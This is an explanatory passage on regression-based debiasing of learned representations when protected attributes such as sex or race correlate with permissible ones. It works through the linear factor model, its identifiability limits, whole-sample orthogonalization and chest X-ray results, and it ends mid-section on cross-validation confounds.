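# Regression-based debiasing of learned representations when protected and permissible attributes are correlated

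## Learned representations, protected attributes and permissible attributes

Regression-based debiasing removes the direct influence of a characteristic such as race or sex from the numbers a computer model uses to describe people, texts or images. It treats that influence as one term in a sum, estimates the term by linear regression, and subtracts it. Race and sex tend to be correlated with other characteristics that a decision may properly depend on, and an ordinary regression mixes their effects. Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*, proposed a version that accounts for this correlation and tested it on data about criminal defendants.

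A *representation*, or embedding, is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that stands in for something more complicated. An image model might turn a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. In a learned representation, training determines what the numbers measure, so nobody has chosen a meaning for the 300th one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common use of these vectors. A hospital runs its images through a large general-purpose model once, shares the vectors instead of the images, and lets others train small classifiers on them. Any unwanted information in a vector can then affect many decisions. The same algebra applies to lists that people put together by hand, such as a defendant's age and counts of earlier offences. Bower and colleagues used a list of this kind in their experiment.

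### How race and sex get into a representation

A learned vector can encode race or sex even when neither was an input to the model. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained simple linear classifiers to predict sex and race from three existing image models' vectors for 15,000 patients' chest X-rays. The classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 for sex and from 0.68 to 0.78 for race. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Even the vectors from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model with no medical specialism, gave 0.98 for sex.

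The same is true of brain scans. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier using vectors from the best of five models recovered sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on one dataset and 0.95 on another, though nobody had trained the model to detect sex. The weakest model gave just under 0.70. For text, classifiers in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) predicted users' gender from language-model vectors of their self-descriptions with 66 to 75 per cent accuracy. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple classifiers on vectors of Reddit comments often predicted the writer's personal attributes better than a naive guess.

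Experts may not know that the information is there. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61, so neither explains the result. Because these networks were trained specifically to predict race, their scores show what information about race an X-ray contains. Askari and Golnari's lower scores for race better indicate how much of that information a simple classifier can recover from the vectors of a model built for another purpose.

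The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that deleting a protected attribute such as sex from a dataset generally doesn't remove the information about it, because other features are redundant with it. A visit to one website may correlate too weakly with being female to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history holds many such visits. Suppose that each of many independent features follows a normal distribution in both groups, with means 0.2 standard deviations apart. One feature predicts the group with an AUROC of about 0.56, and a hundred together reach about 0.92, even after the column for sex is deleted.

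### Two kinds of attribute

Suppose a hospital ranks patients for treatment by a score computed from their scans. The score should depend on the severity of disease but not on sex itself. In this example, sex is the *protected attribute*, written x, a characteristic whose direct influence on the representation y someone wants to remove. Severity is the *permissible attribute*, written z, on which the decision may legitimately depend.

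Data cannot determine which attributes belong in z. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, point out that anyone who alleges discrimination has already assumed an answer. If a woman at a consulting firm compares her treatment with that of men in the same position, she implicitly accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more.

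The permissible attribute is also usually hidden. A scan reflects severity but does not measure it. In Bower and colleagues' example, x is race and z is a person's true propensity to commit a crime, which no dataset records.

If men in the hospital are on average sicker than women, the vectors will reveal sex by two routes. Sex may alter the scan directly, through anatomy, and severity, which is correlated with sex, also alters it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, stress that a representation containing only medically relevant features can still reveal a patient's group, because those features differ between groups. A high AUROC for sex therefore doesn't prove that sex directly influences the vector. He and colleagues make a similar distinction for privacy, separating what a diagnosis already reveals about a sensitive attribute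 from what the vector adds among people with the same diagnosis.

### Covariance, regression and confounding

An example with four imaginary patients illustrates the statistics. Let x be 0 for women and 1 for men, let z be severity, and let one coordinate of the representation equal exactly 1 + x + 2z.

| Patient | Sex (x) | Severity (z) | Coordinate (y) | Residual from regressing y on x | y minus the direct effect of sex |
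|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Beth | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of x and y in the table is 0.75.

*Least-squares regression* of y on x finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, here 0.75/0.25 = 3. Because x takes only two values, the slope equals the difference between the group averages, which are 5 for the men and 2 for the women.

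The *residuals* are y minus the line's predictions, and their covariance with x is exactly zero. In the lecture slides *OVB, Interactions, and the Bridge to OLS*, Cunningham (2026) emphasises that this holds by construction for any data, so it is not evidence that the slope measures a real influence.

In this example, the slope is 3, but the direct effect of sex is only 1. The other 2 points come from severity, which is one unit higher on average among the men. Beth and Carl are equally ill, and Carl starts one point ahead. Removing all 3 points widens the gap between them, leaving Carl two points behind. Subtracting only the direct effect puts both at 3. The men then still average 4 and the women 2, because the men in the table are sicker.

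A third variable *confounds* the relation between two others when it is related to both in a way that distorts their apparent relation. Bower and colleagues treat the protected attribute as the confounder. Sex affects the representation and is correlated with severity, so regressing y on z alone gives a slope of 2.5 per unit of severity instead of the true 2. Estimating the slope on sex raises the same problem with the roles reversed, as an *omitted-variable problem*. If the regression leaves out severity, the coefficient on sex absorbs part of severity's effect.

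Cunningham illustrates the omission with data on 45 American occupations. Regressing an occupation's prestige on its income level gives a slope of 1.080. Adding education, which has a correlation of 0.73 with income, cuts the slope to 0.599. The slope when a variable is omitted exactly equals the slope when it is included, plus the omitted variable's coefficient times the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. Here education's coefficient is 0.546 and the slope from regressing education on income is about 0.88, so 0.599 + 0.546 × 0.88 gives 1.080. Cunningham's slide mistakenly replaces 0.88 with 0.595, the slope from regressing income on education.

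The gap between the two slopes disappears if the omitted variable has no effect of its own or is uncorrelated with the included one. Cunningham cautions that algebra shows only that the slopes differ, and that calling the difference "bias" is a causal claim. Debiasing a representation also relies on a causal claim, that the vector arises as a sum of direct influences.

### Three definitions of parity

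Let s be any output computed about a person, whether a vector, a score or a decision, and let t be the true outcome to be predicted. We write ⊥ for "is statistically independent of" and | for "among people with the same".

*Demographic parity* is s ⊥ x. The output has the same distribution in every protected group.

Ritov and colleagues define *conditional parity*, written s ⊥ x | z, as the requirement that, for each value of z, the distribution of s is the same for all values of x.

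*Equalized odds* means that predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome (s ⊥ x | t). For a yes-or-no prediction, the false-positive and false-negative rates are then the same across groups.

Ritov and colleagues treat demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases of conditional parity, the first conditioning on nothing and the second on the true outcome. They illustrate the difference with an American Civil Liberties Union statistic that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. This statistic compares raw rates, so it tests demographic parity. If the groups used cannabis at different rates, a police force that charged every user and nobody else would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds.

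Neither demographic nor conditional parity implies the other. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, yet an analysis by department found a small bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. Overall rates can also be equal when individual departments treat men and women unequally, if the differences cancel out.

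The result then depends on what z includes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an employer who sets needlessly high educational requirements because one group meets them less often. Comparing only applicants with equal education hides this discrimination. Equalized odds has a related weakness, since the true outcome may be a coarse proxy for the attribute that matters. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. If the vectors of all diagnosed patients must have the same distribution in both groups, patients who are not equally ill are given the same vector.

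An unfair score can look fair when z is hidden. Ritov and colleagues imagine a test score that equals ability, which is z here, plus random noise and a bonus for members of the group with the higher average ability. If the bonus equals the gap in average ability times the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of ability within a group, the best statistical estimate of a person's ability from the score uses the same formula for both groups. A selector who treats equal scores equally then makes the most accurate choice available, and removing the bonus would make selection worse. But among equally able people, those from the group with the lower average ability get lower scores on average, so conditional parity fails.

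If a representation satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from it alone. This is useful because correcting the representation once is enough to guarantee conditional parity for every later classifier that uses it as its only input.

### The aim of the 2018 method

Bower and colleagues ask for something weaker. Writing y_db for the debiased representation, their aim is

Cov(y_db, x | z) = 0.

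Among people with the same permissible attributes, the debiased representation should have no covariance with the protected attribute. This condition is called a "first-order approximation" because conditional parity implies it, but it does not imply conditional parity. Parity requires the vector to have the same distribution in every group, while zero covariance with a two-valued attribute requires only that the two groups have the same average.

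Suppose that, at one level of severity, every woman has the value 3 on some coordinate, while half the men have 1 and half have 5. Both sexes average 3, so the covariance between sex and the coordinate is zero at that level, but a rule that flags values above 4 still flags half the men and none of the women. If all the quantities are jointly normal, zero conditional covariance guarantees conditional independence. Bower and colleagues assume normal distributions in their theory, but race and sex coded as 0 or 1 are not normally distributed.

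Under this weaker aim, a weighted sum of the corrected coordinates still has no conditional covariance with x, but a threshold or a neural network applied to them may bring the difference back. Askari and Golnari found a similar gap with *linear erasure*, a linear map fitted so that no linear predictor can recover the protected attribute. On one model's vectors, it lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. Their erasure targeted the overall covariance rather than the covariance among people with the same z, but both corrections control only averages, so both can leave information that a nonlinear model can recover.

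Bower and colleagues write that an ideal output would keep only the part of the representation due to the permissible attributes. Nobody observes that part, so they remove the part due to the protected attribute instead. They first model the representation as y = Ax + Bz + e, where x stands for the protected attribute, z for the permissible attributes and e for noise, and z may vary with x. They then estimate A, the direct effect of the protected attribute, with a regression that compares only people who plausibly share the same z, as Beth and Carl do. Finally, they subtract the estimated Ax from each person's vector, which requires knowing that person's x.

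## The linear factor model

Bower and colleagues pair the equation for the representation with a second one, which describes how the permissible attributes vary with the protected ones:

y = Ax + Bz + e

z = Γx + w

Statisticians call the first equation a *factor model* because a few underlying variables, called factors, account for variation that many measured coordinates share. The terms are as follows, where d is the number of coordinates, k the number of protected attributes and l the number of permissible attributes.

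| Symbol | Size | Meaning | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | d numbers | the representation | usually |
| x | k numbers | the protected attributes | sometimes |
| z | l numbers | the permissible attributes | no |
| A | d × k matrix | loadings: how strongly each coordinate responds to x | no |
| B | d × l matrix | loadings: how strongly each coordinate responds to z | no |
| e | d numbers | noise peculiar to the person | no |
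| Γ | l × k matrix | confounding slope: how z changes on average with x | no |
| w | l numbers | the part of z that x does not predict | no |

Each entry of A is the change in one coordinate when one protected attribute rises by one unit and z stays the same. The equations have no constant term because every variable is a deviation from its mean. For the four imaginary patients, A is 1, B is 2 and e is zero. Γ is 1 because the men are on average one unit sicker than the women, and w is each patient's deviation from the average for their sex, which is half a unit above or below.

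In the defendant data, y has only about six entries, and x is recorded. Word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector, are harder to correct. For them, x is how far a word leans towards one gender, and nobody observes it.

### What the equations assume

The first equation assumes that influences add together, so being male shifts a coordinate by the same amount at every level of severity. Leek and Storey (2007) used a similar equation for gene activity in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, and they argue that an additive form is quite general. If a hidden factor has a curved effect, the analyst can include its square, or any other function of it, as a further factor.

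For debiasing, this works only if the extra factors depend on severity alone. If a disease looks different in men's and women's scans, the model needs a factor equal to sex times severity. That factor can't count as permissible, because a man and a woman who are equally ill have different values of it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012) warn in *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor ...* that even a recorded nuisance, such as the batch in which a laboratory processed a sample, may interact with other factors. A simple linear term for it may then work poorly.

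The second equation is also linear. If x is a single variable coded 0 or 1, this assumption imposes no restriction, because a straight line can pass through any two group averages. With a continuous attribute such as age, severity might rise slowly and then steeply, and a straight line would not capture that change in slope.

The noise e must be independent of x and z. Bower and colleagues also assume that e is normal, with the same covariance matrix for everyone, and that x is normal. They don't specify a distribution for w. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015) use the same two equations in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* but allow x to be binary. They require w to be normal and independent of x, and the noise to be independent across coordinates.

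The independence of e is a strong assumption. Suppose the hospital scans most women on one machine and most men on another, and the machines produce slightly different images. The machine's effect is then correlated with sex, so it can't be part of e. The analyst has to include the machine in z, which keeps its effect in the representation, or in x, which removes it. If the analyst leaves it out of both, the estimate of A will include some of its effect.

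Bower and colleagues also assume that k and l are much smaller than d, though their algorithms do not require this. The assumption is natural for a vector of 768 numbers but less so for the six numbers that describe a defendant. It matters most when an analyst tries to infer hidden factors from how the coordinates vary together.

### What a regression on x alone estimates

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

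y = Ax + B(Γx + w) + e = (A + BΓ)x + (Bw + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with x because w and e are. A least-squares regression of y on x over the whole sample therefore estimates **A + BΓ** rather than A. This is the omitted-variable formula in matrix form, with z as the omitted variable. For the four patients, it gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the slope found earlier.

As with a single omitted variable, the excess BΓ is zero if Γ = 0 or B = 0. With several permissible attributes, it can also be zero because their contributions cancel. More awkwardly, the excess can cancel the direct effect A. If A is −2 for some coordinate and BΓ is 2, the coordinate looks unrelated to the protected attribute even though the direct effect is large.

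### Why the attributes might be correlated

A nonzero Γ can arise in several ways. The protected attribute may influence the permissible one, as when a disease progresses faster in men. The two may also have a common cause. For example, the region where a person grew up may affect both their religion (protected) and their schooling (permissible).

Selection into the data can create a correlation that the wider population lacks. If men put off going to hospital until they are seriously ill, male patients will be sicker than female patients even if the disease is equally severe in both sexes overall. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed give the example of a study that, towards its end, accepts patients with a better prognosis. The date of a sample then predicts prognosis inside the study, but a classifier that relies on it has little value for patients outside it.

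In a small sample, a hidden factor can differ between groups by chance alone. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, randomly split 20 tissue samples into two groups of 10 and tested every gene for a difference between the groups. Since the labels were random, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in each of three random splits they were far from even. One explanation is that a hidden factor affecting many genes happened to differ between the groups, shifting all those genes together. In a small set of scans, the men could likewise happen to be sicker than the women, and every coordinate that responds to severity would then differ by sex.

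The two equations do not specify why x and z are correlated. Γ is the slope from a regression of z on x, which exists whatever the cause of the correlation. If x and z are jointly normal, one could equally well write x as a multiple of z plus independent noise.

The meaning of BΓ depends on why the attributes are correlated. If sex influences severity, BΓ is the part of sex's effect that passes through severity, and A + BΓ is the total effect. If region explains the correlation between religion and schooling, BΓ is not an effect of religion. If the correlation comes from how patients are selected, a change in the hospital's admissions policy can change Γ but leaves A the same.

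Debiasing requires interpreting A causally. Wang and colleagues decline to interpret their own model this way, although they note that A would be the causal effect of x if the equations described how the data arise.

### The model's origins in genomics

A gene-expression study measures how active each of thousands of genes is in a tissue sample, so y may have thousands of coordinates. Researchers typically want to know which genes vary with some observed x, such as a disease, but hidden variables make this harder to determine. Sun, Zhang and Owen (2012) mention the batch, the technician and the ancestry of the people studied in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing Adjusted for Latent Variables*. Leek and Storey use age as an example. If the people with the disease are older than those without it, genes that respond only to age will appear to respond to the disease.

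Bower and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Leek and Storey with introducing the model. As Sun and colleagues write it, that paper's equation has the same three parts: an observed variable with its loadings, hidden factors with their loadings, and noise. But Leek and Storey had already used an additive model with hidden factors in 2007, and Gerard and Stephens trace the statistical literature on such models back to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923.

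This first equation allows x and z to be correlated but does not describe how. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second, z = Γx + w, which gives the pair of equations that Bower and colleagues use. The mathematics is the same in both fields, but the wanted and unwanted parts are swapped.

| Term | In Wang and colleagues' gene studies | In debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| x | the variable of interest, such as disease | the protected attribute |
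| z | hidden artefacts, such as batch | hidden permissible attributes |
| Ax | the finding | the part to subtract |
| Bz | a nuisance | the part to keep |

Both fields need A. A geneticist reports it, and someone debiasing a representation estimates it in order to subtract Ax.

Wang and colleagues call A the direct effect and A + BΓ the marginal effect. In one of their datasets, x was people's sex, and most of its marginal effects on gene activity were very small. But after they adjusted for hidden confounders, sex had statistically significant direct effects on some genes. A small marginal effect is therefore poor evidence that sex does not affect a gene, and the same is true for a coordinate of a representation.

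The methods most similar to debiasing are those for "removing unwanted variation" (RUV) when the factor of interest is unobserved. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed wanted to clean a dataset before anyone had decided what to study in it, so they had to preserve a signal they could not observe. They describe the problem that arises when the unwanted factor is correlated with that signal. Suppose one batch contains most of the samples of one cancer subtype and another batch contains most of the samples of a second subtype. Subtracting each batch's average then removes much of the difference between the subtypes. In the notation used here, the correction subtracts (A + BΓ)x when only Ax was unwanted.

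### Why data on y and x cannot separate A from BΓ

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of A + BΓ, but it does not reveal how much of the total is A. To prove this, take any l × k matrix M and define

A* = A + BM and z* = z − Mx.

Putting these into the first equation gives

A*x + Bz* + e = Ax + BMx + Bz − BMx + e = Ax + Bz + e = y.

The second equation also keeps its form, because z* = (Γ − M)x + w. The new confounding slope is Γ* = Γ − M, and A* + BΓ* = A + BΓ. For each person, only the unobserved z changes. Since y, x, e and w stay the same, assumptions about the distributions of the noise terms cannot distinguish the new parameters from the old ones.

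For all four patients, each of the last three columns gives severities that, with B = 2, reproduce the observed coordinate exactly.

| Patient | Sex (x) | Coordinate (y) | Severity if A = 1 | Severity if A = 3 | Severity if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dan | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

If A is 1, Beth and Carl are equally ill, and the correction should subtract one point from each man's coordinate. If A is 3, men and women are equally ill on average, Carl is as ill as Ann, and the correction should subtract three points. If A is 0, the men's higher coordinates entirely reflect worse illness, and no correction is needed. Someone who sees only sex and the coordinate cannot tell which value of A is correct.

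With many coordinates, the ambiguity is narrower. After a regression on x, the residuals are Bw + e. If the noise is independent across coordinates and the hidden factors affect enough of them (there must be at least 2l + 1 coordinates in all), an analyst can use the covariance of the residuals to find the directions in which z moves the representation. Wang and colleagues show that the analyst can then recover the part of A orthogonal to those directions, but not the part along them.

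The matrix M has l × k entries, so with one protected and one permissible attribute, only one number remains unknown, even if the representation has 768 coordinates. But that number determines how much of the group difference along the severity direction to attribute to sex. Finding it requires outside information, such as which people share the same z.

### An example with two coordinates

Let x be a single protected attribute with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1), such as a suitably rescaled age. Let Γ = 0.5 and Var(w) = 0.75. The variance of z is then 0.5² + 0.75 = 1, and its correlation with x is 0.5. With A = (0.4, 0) and B = (1, 0.5), the two coordinates are

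y₁ = 0.4x + z + e₁

y₂ = 0.5z + e₂.

The noise can have any variance, since it does not affect the coefficients. The whole-sample coefficients are

A + BΓ = (0.4 + 1 × 0.5, 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) = (0.9, 0.25).

The permissible attribute accounts for more than half of the first coefficient and, because x has no direct effect on y₂, all of the second.

Here M is a single number, m. For any m, the same data are compatible with direct effects of (0.4 + m, 0.5m) and a confounding slope of 0.5 − m. Setting m = 0.5 gives direct effects of (0.9, 0.25) and no confounding. Setting m = −0.4 gives direct effects of (0, −0.2) and a slope of 0.9, so the only direct effect is negative and on the second coordinate. No value of m makes both direct effects zero, so someone who knew B could tell that x has some direct effect, but not which coordinate it acts on.

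Observing z would remove the ambiguity, but the correlation would still reduce precision somewhat. The variance of the estimate of A would be 1 + 0.25/0.75, or 4/3, times what it would be if x and z were uncorrelated, according to Wang and colleagues' variance formula rescaled for Var(w) = 0.75. Matching the precision of the uncorrelated case would therefore take a third more people.

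## Regressing on the protected attribute over the whole sample

The simplest correction ignores the permissible attribute. An analyst who knows everyone's protected attribute regresses each coordinate of the representation on it over the whole sample and keeps the residuals. This method is fast and needs no outside information about z.

Suppose the sample has n people. Let Y be the n × d matrix whose rows are their representations and X the n × k matrix whose rows are their protected attributes, with the mean subtracted from every column. The least-squares slopes are

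Ĉ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,

and the debiased data are

Y_db = Y − XĈ = (I − P)Y, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Multiplying a column by P gives its best linear fit on X. Multiplying the debiased data by Xᵀ gives XᵀY − XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = 0, so in this sample every coordinate has zero covariance with every protected attribute. If the attribute has several categories, as race does, X has a 0/1 column for all but one of them, and the procedure amounts to subtracting each group's mean.

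For the four imaginary patients, subtracting the fitted part and adding back the overall mean of 3.5 gives 2.5 for Ann and Carl and 4.5 for Beth and Dan. Both sexes now average 3.5.

The *Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem* describes what happens when someone uses these residuals in a later linear regression. Let t be an outcome, also centred, and regress it on Y and X together, with coefficients β on Y and γ on X. Regressing t on Y_db alone then gives the same β. To see why, substitute Y = Y_db + XĈ, with r for the errors:

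t = Yβ + Xγ + r = Y_db β + X(Ĉβ + γ) + r.

The columns of Y_db are uncorrelated with those of X, so dropping the X term does not change the best β. Each coordinate gets the weight it would have in a regression that controlled for the protected attribute.

The predictions do change, because they lose the X term. In the four-patient example, severity equals 0.5y − 0.5x − 0.5 exactly. Regressing severity on the debiased coordinate also gives a slope of 0.5, but it predicts 0.5 for Ann and Carl, whose true severities are 0 and 1, and 1.5 for Beth and Dan, whose true severities are 1 and 2. The predictions are half a unit too high for both women and half a unit too low for both men.

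### The smallest change that removes all covariance

An appendix to *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, proves that no other correction removes all covariance with x while changing the representation less. Among all random vectors y′ with Cov(y′, x) = 0, the one with the smallest expected squared distance from y is

y′ = y − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁺ (x − E[x]).

Here Σ_yx is the matrix of covariances between y and x, Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of x, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The formula gives the least-squares residual, shifted to preserve the mean of y.

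The proof treats random variables as vectors, with E[uv] as the inner product of u and v, so two centred variables with zero covariance are orthogonal. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the proof can handle each coordinate separately. Subtracting a coordinate's projection onto x gives the nearest variable orthogonal to x, and this projection is a least-squares regression. Shifting the mean would increase the distance without affecting the covariance, so the best correction leaves the mean unchanged. The same y′ is optimal even if errors in some directions are weighted more heavily than others.

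The theorem requires finite variances but no factor model. The paper calls the correction "Oracle LEACE" because, unlike LEACE, it uses the true x of each person it corrects.

For the four patients, the optimal correction moves everyone by 1.5 points. Subtracting only the direct effect of sex, again keeping the mean, would move everyone by half a point but leave a covariance of 0.5 with sex. The theorem requires zero covariance over the whole population, which rules out this smaller change. It shows how best to remove the overall covariance, but doesn't establish that removing it is the right aim.

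### The permissible signal that goes too

Under the factor model, the whole-sample slope is A + BΓ, so the procedure subtracts (A + BΓ)x and leaves

y_db = Bw + e.

The regression removes the direct effect Ax, as intended, but it also removes BΓx. Only w, the part of the permissible attribute that x does not predict, remains. With a single permissible attribute, the share of its variance removed is the squared correlation between x and z. This share is a quarter in the two-coordinate example, where the correlation is 0.5, and half for the four patients. If severity were perfectly correlated with sex, the regression would remove all information about severity.

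The loss can affect coordinates that needed no correction. In the two-coordinate example, x has no direct effect on y₂, yet the procedure subtracts 0.25x from it. If two people have the same z but their values of x differ by one unit, their expected y₂ is the same before the correction and differs by 0.25 afterwards.

None of this matters if Γ is zero, and someone who wants to remove every linear trace of x may accept the loss. But checking that the residuals have zero covariance with x does not reveal the loss.

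### Adjusting the strength of the correction

*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) proposed whole-sample regression as a general way to prepare data for any model. The method treats each feature as a vector with one entry per person and projects it onto the space at right angles to all the protected columns. On a dataset of about 45,000 people and 103 unprotected features, the method took less than 200 milliseconds.

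Their version has a strength parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the method removes the whole fitted part, and at λ = 1 it returns the raw data. In between, it subtracts (1 − λ)(A + BΓ)x, which leaves a fraction λ of the original covariance. They introduced the parameter to trade fairness against accuracy, and it can't be relied on to keep the permissible signal. For the four patients, λ = 2/3 happens to subtract exactly the direct effect, but in the two-coordinate example the first coordinate would need λ = 5/9 and the second λ = 1, so no single value works. Even for one coordinate, we can't determine the right value from data on x and y alone.

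He, Burghardt and Lerman also prove the result about regression coefficients given above, and use it to argue that the debiased features are almost as interpretable as the originals. The proof works only for ordinary linear regression with λ = 0, although in practice they found similar coefficients for other values of λ and for logistic regression.

They tested the method on three standard datasets covering credit, criminal defendants and income. The debiased features had average correlations of 0.993 to 0.994 with the originals. A correlation of 0.994 results when a feature's original correlation with the protected attribute was about 0.11. Many such weak correlations can add up to a strong signal, as with the browsing history described earlier, so small changes to individual features can matter in combination.

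At a given level of fairness, models that used the debiased features were generally more accurate than the competing methods. In a synthetic example, full removal still reduced accuracy from 0.870 to 0.811. On the income data, where the protected attribute was age, a second model could guess people's age class from the predictions of a logistic regression with 67 per cent accuracy, no better than always naming the most common class. It reached 72 per cent from the predictions of a random forest and 73 per cent from those of a nonlinear support vector machine, so these two models still used age even though the features had zero covariance with it.

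### Chest X-rays

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, applied the same projection to learned vectors, removing age, sex and race together. They used two American collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC and CheXpert, with about 181,000 and 76,000 training scans. The vectors came from three existing encoders:

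- the CXR Foundation Model, which Google trained on more than 800,000 scans from India and the United States using disease labels, and which gives 1,376 numbers per scan
- CheSS, trained without labels on 4.8 million South Korean scans, which gives 2,048
- a conventional disease classifier, which gives 1,024

The foundation model's vectors were available only for MIMIC, so there were five combinations of model and dataset. In each, linear classifiers predicted sex and 14 diagnostic labels from the vectors.

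| Dataset and encoder | AUROC for sex, before | AUROC for sex, after | Mean diagnostic AUROC, before | Mean diagnostic AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, foundation model | 0.979 | 0.507 | 0.789 | 0.778 |
| MIMIC, CheSS | 0.945 | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| MIMIC, disease classifier | 0.832 | 0.456 | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| CheXpert, CheSS | 0.946 | 0.499 | 0.710 | 0.723 |
| CheXpert, disease classifier | 0.868 | 0.496 | 0.720 | 0.721 |

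Race became equally hard to recover. With the foundation model, for example, the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.871 to 0.509.

The small changes in diagnostic performance are not very surprising, because X has only four columns here (age, female, Black and Asian), so the correction can alter the 1,376-number vector in at most four directions. The foundation model's largest loss was on the label "No Finding", where performance fell from 0.801 to 0.770. Before the correction, the model's predictions for that label fell steeply with age. If older patients really are less likely to have a clear X-ray, some of what the correction removed was permissible signal.

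AUROC also doesn't reflect a practical drawback, because it depends only on how a classifier ranks patients. *Sensitivity*, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier flags, depends on where their scores lie relative to a fixed threshold. On MIMIC, the foundation model's sensitivity fell from 0.612 to 0.485 for fluid around the lungs and from 0.351 to 0.169 for an enlarged heart. The other two encoders had similar falls on MIMIC, but on CheXpert sensitivity for these two conditions changed little. A new threshold might recover much of the loss, but a hospital that kept the old one would miss more cases of disease.

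Weber and colleagues suggest that where a protected attribute matters medically, the model should include it as a separate, visible predictor. In a linear model, including x as a predictor alongside the residuals restores everything the subtraction removed, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. The predictions then depend on x again, but the extent of that dependence is visible.

### Zero by construction

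Weber and colleagues' most striking result, from regressing the classifier's scores for each disease on age, sex and race, is also their least informative. Before the correction, most coefficients were large and highly significant. For instance, ten extra years of age raised the foundation model's predicted odds of fluid around the lungs by about 52 per cent. After the correction, every coefficient was 0 and every p-value was 1.

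These values would appear whatever the data. The scores (before conversion to probabilities) are a weighted sum of the corrected coordinates, s = Y_db v, plus a constant. The coefficients from regressing them on X are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀs = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY_db v = 0,

because XᵀY_db is zero. The weights v make no difference, and random numbers in place of the X-ray vectors would give the same result. If protected attributes merely had no effect on the scores, chance would still produce small nonzero coefficients and p-values spread between 0 and 1. A full column of ones is a sign that the test could not have failed.

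The identity holds only if the correction and the check use the same people. For new scans, Weber and colleagues compute a new projection from the test patients' own attributes and vectors instead of reusing the slopes from the training data. They acknowledge that the zeros hold "by construction", even for a single test patient, and warn that the estimated effects then have a large variance. With one patient whose x is not zero, the fit is perfect, and the coefficient is zero because the projection has removed the entire vector.

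Refitting also makes a patient's corrected vector depend on who else is in the batch. If Beth and Carl, who are equally ill, arrive together, the slope between them is 1, the direct effect of sex, and the correction rightly gives them the same value. If Ann and Dan arrive together, the slope is 5, and they also get the same value, although Dan is two units sicker.

The alternative is to estimate Ĉ once, on training data, and subtract xĈ (with x as a row) from each new person's vector. This works for one patient at a time and gives the same patient the same result every day. The covariance with x in the new data will not be exactly zero. The remaining slope is the slope in the new data minus the slope from training, which reflects sampling error and any real change between the two populations. If a second hospital has the same A and B but a different confounding slope, Γ_new, the remaining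 slope is B(Γ_new − Γ), apart from sampling error. A check for zero covariance in new data can therefore fail, so passing it is some evidence that the training slope still fits.

### Predictions worse than chance

The choice of sample also matters when researchers test a model by *cross-validation*, in which they split the data into parts (folds), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each fold. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the sex of 217 people from brain scans. Men's brains are larger on average, and the researchers wanted to find out whether scans reveal sex apart from brain size. Brain size is therefore x here and sex is the outcome t, with a correlation of about 0.65 between them in these data.

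Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation sometimes pushed accuracy significantly below chance. A model with no useful information should do no worse than chance, so the procedure itself must have caused the below-chance accuracy.

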